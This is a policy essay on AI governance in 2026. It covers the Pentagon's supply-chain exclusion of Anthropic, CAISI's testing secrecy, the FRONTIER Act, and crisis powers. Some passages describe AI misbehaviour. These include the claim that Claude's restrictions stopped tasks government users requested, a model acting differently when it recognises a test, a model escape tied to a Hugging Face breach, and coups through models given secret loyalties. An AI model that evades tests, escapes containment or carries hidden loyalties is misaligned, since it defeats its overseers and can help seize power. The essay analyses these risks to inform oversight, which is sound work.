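| Defense Production Act | Anthropic would have to supply Claude without its limits. | Hegseth threatened this but didn't do it. |
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. | A California judge ruled it unlawful retaliation. |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. | The same judge ruled it unlawful. |
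| Designation under a procurement law | The Department excludes Anthropic from its national security systems. | The same judge ruled it unlawful. |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law | The Department and its contractors remove Claude from the Department's systems. | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her within about a month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the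 exclusion two to one.

The Department's case was mainly about reliability. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so officials couldn't be sure that the next one would do what they needed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made officials wonder whether the company might one day disable its software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that Anthropic could criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. Hegseth also argued that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate.

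Anthropic denied wanting any such role. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions, as *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reports. The government's behaviour also made its fears hard to believe. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos in April. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

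The two courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The statute Lin interpreted concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, and the Washington majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

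Lin and the majority disagreed more directly about why officials acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority found that they excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. Both explanations could be partly true. The Department was free to change suppliers, as Lin accepted, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business looks much more like abuse, since it did nothing to make military systems more reliable. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, which would make the ban much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

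Neither ruling is final. The government plans to appeal Lin's, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

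### The same powers in an emergency

If government testers found that a model running on thousands of official computers was sending out secret files, officials would want to order its removal immediately, extend the order to contractors, keep the evidence secret and hear the company's objections later. Hegseth used much the same powers against Anthropic. The Washington majority accepted that the need for speed allowed him to exclude the company before hearing from it, and that he could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude.

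A government that can dictate the terms on which a company supplies a frontier model can strengthen or remove the model's safeguards, depending on who holds office. Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report dangerous capabilities, and Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a company's limits on surveillance and killing.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also objects to the uncertainty for other contractors. If they are right, a company that depends on military contracts has a strong reason never to set such limits.

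### Taking over a state with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much worse abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Advanced AI could do the work of many of these people.

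As a rough illustration, suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but a smaller group is still easier to keep loyal.

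Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after thousands of offices had started using the model. Or a few people with sole access to the strongest models could use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else could respond.

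The dispute with Anthropic involves two of these. Anthropic refused to drop limits covering surveillance and killing, which are among the jobs where a refusal by human staff matters most. Michael worried that a private company could hide "biases or backdoors" in a model the military relied on. He gave no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but Davidson and his colleagues also take the general danger seriously.

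Their argument is mostly a forecast. No army in 2026 could replace most of its soldiers with AI, and Amodei himself thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing. The danger would grow as models became more reliable, which is also when governments would most want to use them.

### How much influence the industry has bought

Regulatory capture can happen through ordinary politics, without a coup. The AI industry's election spending achieved little in 2026, when groups that favoured more regulation outspent their opponents by about 60%.

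Some of the industry's money went to groups that favour regulation, though. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them, Public First Action. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, on the theory that it wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford. That is a fair concern about any company that asks for regulation, but it applies poorly to laws such as California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its stricter duties.

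Lobbying seems to have worked better than election spending. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though much of that concerned subjects other than AI. In the clearest success, calls from Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly helped to delay and weaken Trump's order on testing, and these may have cost almost nothing. But the administration later dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

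The industry has influence but does not always get its way. The United States hardly has a frontier AI regulator to capture, and much of the lobbying has been about whether to create one. Barnett lists company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates it as reversible, but also as worsening society's dependence on AI, which he considers difficult to reverse. The Pentagon is an example of how such dependence develops. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

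### Who controls what the testers find

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to The Standing. Companies would still submit models, but national security agencies would run a classified process. The government finished its new testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. Members of Congress began asking in August why the evaluations had stopped.

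In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in the story, carried by ABC News, feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into hospital networks could help attackers, and companies that had seen a test's questions could train their models to pass it. Some people welcome the White House's involvement because officials close to the president might get more attention and money for a centre with a tiny budget.

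However, a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish its conclusions. AISI published its results for Mythos without giving readers instructions for an attack. The White House could also publish its results and keep the sensitive details classified.

When a government agency publishes its technical findings, outsiders can tell if officials later overrule them. In September 2019, for example, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local National Weather Service office publicly corrected him. Five days later, the service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement siding with the president. Because the original forecast was public, the public could see the contradiction, and a review later found that the agency's acting head had violated its scientific integrity policy. If officials overruled a classified finding about an AI model, almost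 nobody outside the government would know.

### What could restrain officials

Congress already receives some information about these powers. Hegseth notified several committees when he designated Anthropic a risk. The law allows such a designation only when milder measures aren't reasonably available, but his letters didn't describe which ones he had considered. The committees could have demanded this information, since they can subpoena officials and withhold money. This oversight works only if members want to confront the president, and members of his own party often don't.

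Courts did more in this case. Lin stopped the broadest measures in about a month, which is quick for a lawsuit. But the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, and the main beneficiary was a rich company that could afford to sue. If another supplier agreed to help with mass surveillance, it would have no reason to go to court, and the people under surveillance might never find out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the Washington ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an interest in describing the ruling that way, but judges who defer heavily to officials' claims of urgency will be a weak check when officials make such claims.

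Another possible check is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this for AI agents in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Such training would replace some of the human refusals that Davidson and his colleagues fear losing. It is also compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand, since a model could accept every lawful use and still refuse to help with a coup.

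It is difficult to decide what is lawful. Government lawyers may call a surveillance programme legal for years before a court disagrees, and a model that has only some of the facts could refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. The Washington ruling adds to the difficulty, because the majority treated a developer's training of its model as a possible way of denying the military its use. Companies might need explicit protection from Congress before they would train models to refuse unlawful orders. Limiting refusals to flagrant cases, such as orders to fire on a legislature or cancel an election, would avoid many of the mistakes.

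### Do testers add to the danger?

Testing a model gives a government knowledge it could misuse. The NSA, whose director decides which models Trump's June order covers, also breaks into foreign computer networks. An agency like that may learn of a flaw in a widely used system before anyone has fixed it, and prefer to keep it secret for its own use.

The extra power a government gains from testing models is probably small compared with what it can get by buying them. The Pentagon didn't need a testing programme to put Claude in its systems, and a president who wanted to monitor his opponents could do a lot with an ordinary commercial model. Good testers are also among the few people who might detect a secret loyalty in a model. The danger seems greatest when one agency tests models, uses them for attacks and keeps the results secret. A civilian body that tests models and publishes its conclusions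 adds much less danger.

### Would companies be safer?

Leaving control of advanced AI to companies wouldn't remove the danger of a small group seizing power. The head of a frontier company might have the strongest model before anyone else, and could build secret loyalties into AI systems sold to the army. Companies, importantly, lack the police and prisons that governments have, but citizens can't vote their executives out.

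Companies do not restrain governments very reliably either. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, but Hegseth pointed out he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One supplier's refusal matters only if the others refuse too, and competition gives each of them a reason to accept.

The dispute also weakens the argument that governments will behave better if nobody gives them new powers over AI. The United States had no licensing law or binding federal limit on frontier models in February 2026, but Hegseth used procurement laws written for other purposes and threatened to use a statute from 1950. A law made for AI could give officials more power than they have now, but it could also specify what evidence they need, how long an order lasts and who reviews it. On this evidence, the risk of abuse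 is a much stronger reason to write such powers narrowly than to leave everything to the companies.

### Evidence still to come

If the full Washington court rehears Anthropic's case and requires some evidence of bad intent, officials will find it harder to use the 2018 law against a supplier that openly sets limits. If the court lets the ruling stand, the terms of the next Pentagon contracts will show whether Henderson was right. If suppliers quietly drop every restriction on surveillance, that would be strong evidence that the Secretary's threat worked on companies he did not name.

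The changes made to an AI testing bill between its first draft and the president's signature, and which companies asked for each one, are much better evidence about regulatory capture than total lobbying spending.

CAISI could settle much of this question by publishing again. Officials would happily release good news, so the convincing evidence would be a report that a leading American model had failed a serious test, released while its developer was still on friendly terms with the White House.

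## What institutions the role would require

Even narrowly written powers need officials who can use them well, and a government can't recruit those officials in the week it needs them. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should build up their capacity now and delay most detailed rules until they understand the technology better. They call this "radical optionality", and the argument, which they published in April 2026, has four assumptions:

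- AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody can say with any confidence what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight sooner or later.
- Institutions that can provide competent oversight take years to build.

Governments need to start early mostly because these institutions take a long time to set up. An agency has to find scarce experts, set up secure places to test models, arrange ways to share secrets and get legal powers from a legislature. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a measured response. Nextgov reported in May 2026 that the Tech Force, a federal scheme to hire 1,000 technologists, had so far hired 10. AISI could compare Mythos with three years of earlier models only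 because it had started testing in 2023.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this preparation, even if there is a 95% chance that a given measure achieves nothing. As a rough illustration of why, suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a programme has a 5% chance of making it one percentage point less likely. The programme's expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion, which is 50 times a budget of $100 million. The one percentage point is an invented figure, though, and a testing body would probably run out of people to hire long before it could spend $5 billion well.

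In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) responds to critics on both sides. People who want strict rules immediately think the strategy does too little, while libertarians fear that a government with new authority will find too many uses for it. Bullock can't promise that officials will never abuse that authority, but he thinks companies would also prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one if the public suddenly demanded action.

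The complaint that Winter and Bullock's proposal does too little seems more serious. They acknowledge that a company could probably have released a model like Mythos to the public without warning and broken no law. Even a government with excellent testers could not have stopped the release without the power to delay it. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how officials might misuse them. But if legal powers take years to design, so does a power to delay releases, and that power needs the most careful design.

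On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. As a reader replying to Bullock pointed out, this may also make it hard for Congress to create an AI regulator that keeps its experts and plans when a new president takes office.

### What each function needs

A public AI body, or several bodies sharing the work, would have seven main functions.

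| Function | Legal authority | People | Money | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Duties to report dangerous findings and incidents; protection for staff who speak up | A small office with security clearances | Low | Strict limits on who sees trade secrets |
| Testing models | A right to test before release | Specialists in AI, hacking and biology | High, and rising as tests get longer | Published conclusions |
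| Setting and updating definitions | Power to change thresholds without a new statute | Engineers and lawyers | Low | Public consultation and a legislative veto |
| Ordering a delay or withdrawal | A statute that states the grounds and time limits | A senior official with written technical advice | Low for the state, but possibly high for the company | A fast hearing and a court |
| Protecting model weights | Security standards, in law or in contracts | Counter-intelligence and cybersecurity staff | Moderate for the state, high for companies | Separation from agencies that hack |
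| Responding to a crisis | Temporary powers with triggers agreed beforehand | An on-call team and outside reserves | A standing fund and regular exercises | Automatic expiry |
| Dealing with other governments | Permission to share test results | Diplomats with technical advisers | Low | Legislative approval of binding promises |

Information is the easiest requirement to meet. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea.

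A company's staff may know more than the company reports, but American law protects them poorly if they speak up. California protects most employees who report a violation of law, but not all dangers are illegal. The state's SB 53 also covers warnings about catastrophic risk, but only from certain staff, such as those responsible for assessing or managing that risk. An engineer on another team could be fired for telling the government about a danger that is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Since August 2026 the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not people who report dangers that break no law.

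Officials also need the power to widen or narrow definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set its main compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which officials could raise by regulation but not lower. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, then matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and the new model would fall outside the law. The bill does count computation used for later refinement, which answers part of Ball's objection to such thresholds.

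Winter and Bullock suggest protecting model weights through detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. The Defense Department already does this with cybersecurity. Such conditions would probably reach most leading American companies quickly, but they use the same kind of leverage that Hegseth used against Anthropic. A law that stated the standards openly would take longer to pass, but it would be harder to abuse.

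### Crash tests and resident inspectors

Car safety is an imperfect model for AI testing because the testers get the product in different ways. American carmakers certify their own cars, but officials buy the ones they crash-test from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prepare a special car for the test. AI testers usually examine whatever version the developer gives them before its release.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a car crashes in much the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. The closest case in the car industry is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Researchers from West Virginia found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers could similarly keep checking models after release, although nobody can recall open weights the way a carmaker recalls cars.

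The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors full time at reactor sites, where they can enter the control room and read the same instruments as the operators. An inspector inside an AI company could similarly learn about a dangerous result on the day staff found it, without waiting for a report.

A nuclear reactor has gauges with known safe limits, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI model. Staff can also copy a model to another data centre in hours, while a reactor stays in one place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor down, so its inspectors' findings carry weight that an AI evaluator's don't.

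The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history may be more useful than its methods for designing an AI regulator. Congress created the Commission in 1974 by splitting up an agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator, an Under Secretary for AI Security, inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American technology.

### A model that can attack the power grid

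Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $20 billion plans to release a model in four weeks. Its staff discover that, with enough computing time, the model can take over the control systems of a simulated electricity grid in 4 of 10 attempts. The company has safeguards that block most harmful requests. It would rather not delay the release, because a rival is about to release something similar.

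The government first has to learn that a company has found a dangerous ability in its model. An obvious rule would require the company to report the finding within a few days. The FRONTIER Act gives companies 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but it defines that as a breach involving the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by the model, so a dangerous ability found in a planned test wouldn't count. Officials might learn of it from a company's quarterly summary, though these summaries cover only risks from the company's internal use of its models. They might also hear from an IVO, a licensed private verifier that the largest developers would have to hire. An IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous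 Activity* (2026) describes a different House bill, which would require companies to report dangerous capabilities directly.

Officials need to test a company's model themselves, both without its safeguards, to learn how much harm a theft of the weights could lead to, and with them, to learn how much an ordinary customer could do. The team needs power engineers as well as hackers, because a model that can get into a control room's systems may still be unable to cause a blackout. Two weeks might be enough if a simulated grid already exists, but building one could easily take longer than the company is willing to wait.

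If the testers got past the safeguards in three days, the Secretary could stop the release under the FRONTIER Act by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This includes a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there were no time for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately and explain why in writing.

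A company with this revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine of $10 million a day for defying an order might not deter it. The threat of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks the order probably would.

The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but could choose the hearing officer. No court could block the provisional order in the meantime, except on constitutional grounds. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings, and the company could challenge it in court. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic in about a month, so a company with a good case could wait longer for a judge under this bill than Anthropic did.

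The two orders together could hold the model back for 135 days, about four and a half months. That is close to the four-month gap AISI found between closed and open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks. The delay would therefore be useful mainly if electricity companies spent it repairing their systems.

Finally, the public needs an account of these orders. The Secretary would have to publish a redacted version of any final order, but would not have to publish a provisional one. Congress would get a copy of either within three days. If the company removed the danger during the first 45 days, the Secretary would have to lift the provisional order and publish the reasons, again with redactions. But if the provisional order expired without a final order, voters might never learn that officials had stopped a release, or whether they had a good reason. Congress could fix this by requiring a short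 public account of every order after it ended, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The FRONTIER Act isn't law, so in December 2026 the same case would go quite differently.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No federal duty; California requires regular summaries of risks from internal use | No duty | Signatories of the Code report on the model by about the time of release |
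| Test | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | The AI Office can evaluate models, but its reach before release is unclear |
| Delay | No law written for this purpose | Only general emergency powers | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market; its power before release is unclear |
| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit | Judicial review | The EU courts |
| Public account | The company publishes a report at release; federal testers need not publish | AISI chooses what to publish | Confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can publish |

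Britain's general emergency power is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency is imminent. Ministers did not use it even for Covid-19, so it is a poor plan for dealing with a software release. Of the three, only the EU has a law written for general-purpose AI that includes a power to withdraw a model. But the company could keep using the model in California, where EU officials have little influence.

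### The bills in Congress

The current American bills mostly come from one draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Its sponsors have since moved parts of it separately.

In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, double the current budget. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The illustrative $2.5 million set of long cyber tests described earlier would take an eighth of a $20 million budget, or a fortieth of a $100 million one. A statute would make CAISI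 harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself require a company to hand over a model.

The FRONTIER Act is far more ambitious. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its duties increase with a developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
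|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it trains a model above the compute threshold | Report incidents and publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the precautions are adequate |

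The revenue test leaves a gap for the kind of company whose work outsiders know least about. A start-up that spent billions of investors' dollars but sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and "loss of control" would probably include an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, still wanted to add rules on containing models after that incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the June draft's protections for whistleblowers across the industry. Without them, an employee could be fired for using the bill's confidential reporting channel.

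One clause would make the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a sensible limit on improvised emergency powers. It probably wouldn't have stopped Hegseth, though, because he objected to Anthropic's contract terms rather than claiming that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

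Anthropic had been circulating its own bill privately until Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one in Congress. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making models hard to block, but its treatment by the Pentagon also gave it a fair reason to want a judge involved first. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but a judge who had to understand a classified hacking test overnight might just defer to the government.

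Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Which state laws should Congress override?

The hardest part of these negotiations has been preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on state AI regulation that was originally meant to last ten years. The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

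The companies' argument for preemption is reasonable, because a developer sells the same model in every state and filling out 50 different reporting forms wouldn't make it proportionally safer. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take the lead, but they want Congress to pass a federal rule before it removes the state ones. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so if it removed state rules first, it might not replace them for years. Winter and Bullock add that Congress has never before preempted state regulation of an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

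The FRONTIER Act follows their advice fairly closely. It would regulate catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would preempt state rules only on those subjects. States could still protect children or regulate how employers use AI. The sponsors name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as ones they intend to preempt.

The bill's timing is less careful. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but officials would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For some months, states might be unable to enforce their own rules while the federal ones weren't yet working. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the matching federal duty took effect.

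California's SB 53 already includes a less drastic solution. According to the text carried by CounselStack, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and companies then need to report only under those rules. This would avoid most duplicate reports and leave the state rule in place if the federal one ended.

### Britain's missing bill

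The Labour government elected in 2024 planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers, but it has never introduced it. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for dedicated AI legislation, but Andy Burnham is seeking his international compact first.

The best argument for waiting to make tests compulsory is that companies already give Britain's AISI early access to their models voluntarily, perhaps because it isn't a regulator. A company that disliked a compulsory test could also delay releasing its models in Britain, as several have done in the EU.

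Voluntary access is least dependable when a company has found something embarrassing or is in a hurry. Parliament could require developers to let AISI test their most capable models before selling them in Britain, and leave any decision about a release to someone else. This could keep most of the benefits of voluntary access, since AISI's researchers could remain testers.

### Crisis powers agreed beforehand

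Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful that governments will agree on serious rules before a crisis. Their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that governments should prepare for a crisis now, because a government improvising under pressure may produce bad rules or none.

Governments responded differently to three earlier crises. After the 2008 financial crash, they strengthened banking rules fairly quickly because the harm was widespread and central banks already had the necessary experts and authority. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. Covid-19 was larger than either, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization couldn't make them cooperate.

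Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, beyond research and advice. Conditions defined in advance would automatically activate temporary powers to demand data quickly and restrict how a system operates. Courts and legislatures would oversee the use of these powers. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and allied institutes would form joint response teams and practise together.

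The triggers for emergency powers would be difficult to write. Officials could see within hours that an attack had closed hospitals, but proving that an AI system was responsible might take much longer. Britain and the United States took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack. A useful trigger would therefore depend mainly on visible damage and a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved. Such a trigger would sometimes activate the powers by mistake, which is a good reason to make them expire within days unless a court or legislature extends them.

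Governments could also draft treaties before they are ready to sign them. The United States had a draft agreement on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft treaty on AI could have separate parts for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so that in a crisis governments could adopt only the relevant part. Wilkinson and colleagues call their whole approach second-best, and it wouldn't help much if the first serious crisis were too large to recover from.

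### What each of the four views needs

People who disagree about the government's role would still need many of the same institutions, though often for different reasons.

| Function | Binding rules | Companies, markets and courts | A halt | State development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | To enforce the rules | To supervise private regulators and inform courts and insurers | To find chips and hidden training runs | To let legislators oversee the project |
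| Testing | Before release | To check the private testers | To decide which existing models are too dangerous | By a body outside the project |
| Definitions | To decide which companies the rules cover | To decide who may or must join a scheme | To lower compute limits as algorithms improve | To decide what remains open to private companies |
| Delay or withdrawal | For acute dangers | Little or none, apart from revoking private regulators' licences | As the normal rule, for many years | Through direct orders to the laboratory |
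| Protecting weights | Needed | Needed, perhaps through insurance conditions | Essential for dangerous models that already exist | Essential |
| Crisis response | Needed | Needed, with more emphasis on resilience | Needed for violations and existing models | Needed, including for accidents in the project |
| Other governments | Helpful | Less important | Essential | Needed for allies and to reassure rivals |

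Protecting model weights and responding to crises have the broadest support. Even people who trust companies to manage their own products would probably want the weights protected from foreign spies, and no insurer can organise the defence of a national power grid. Gathering information has almost as much support, although Thierer would object if reporting became a system of permission. Testing is also fairly uncontroversial as long as it is voluntary.

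The sharpest disagreement is over delaying or withdrawing models, and Winter and Bullock's strategy mostly postpones it. A government could spend several years building the other six functions first. During that time, at least in Britain and the United States, a company that found its model could attack the power grid would still decide for itself whether to release it.
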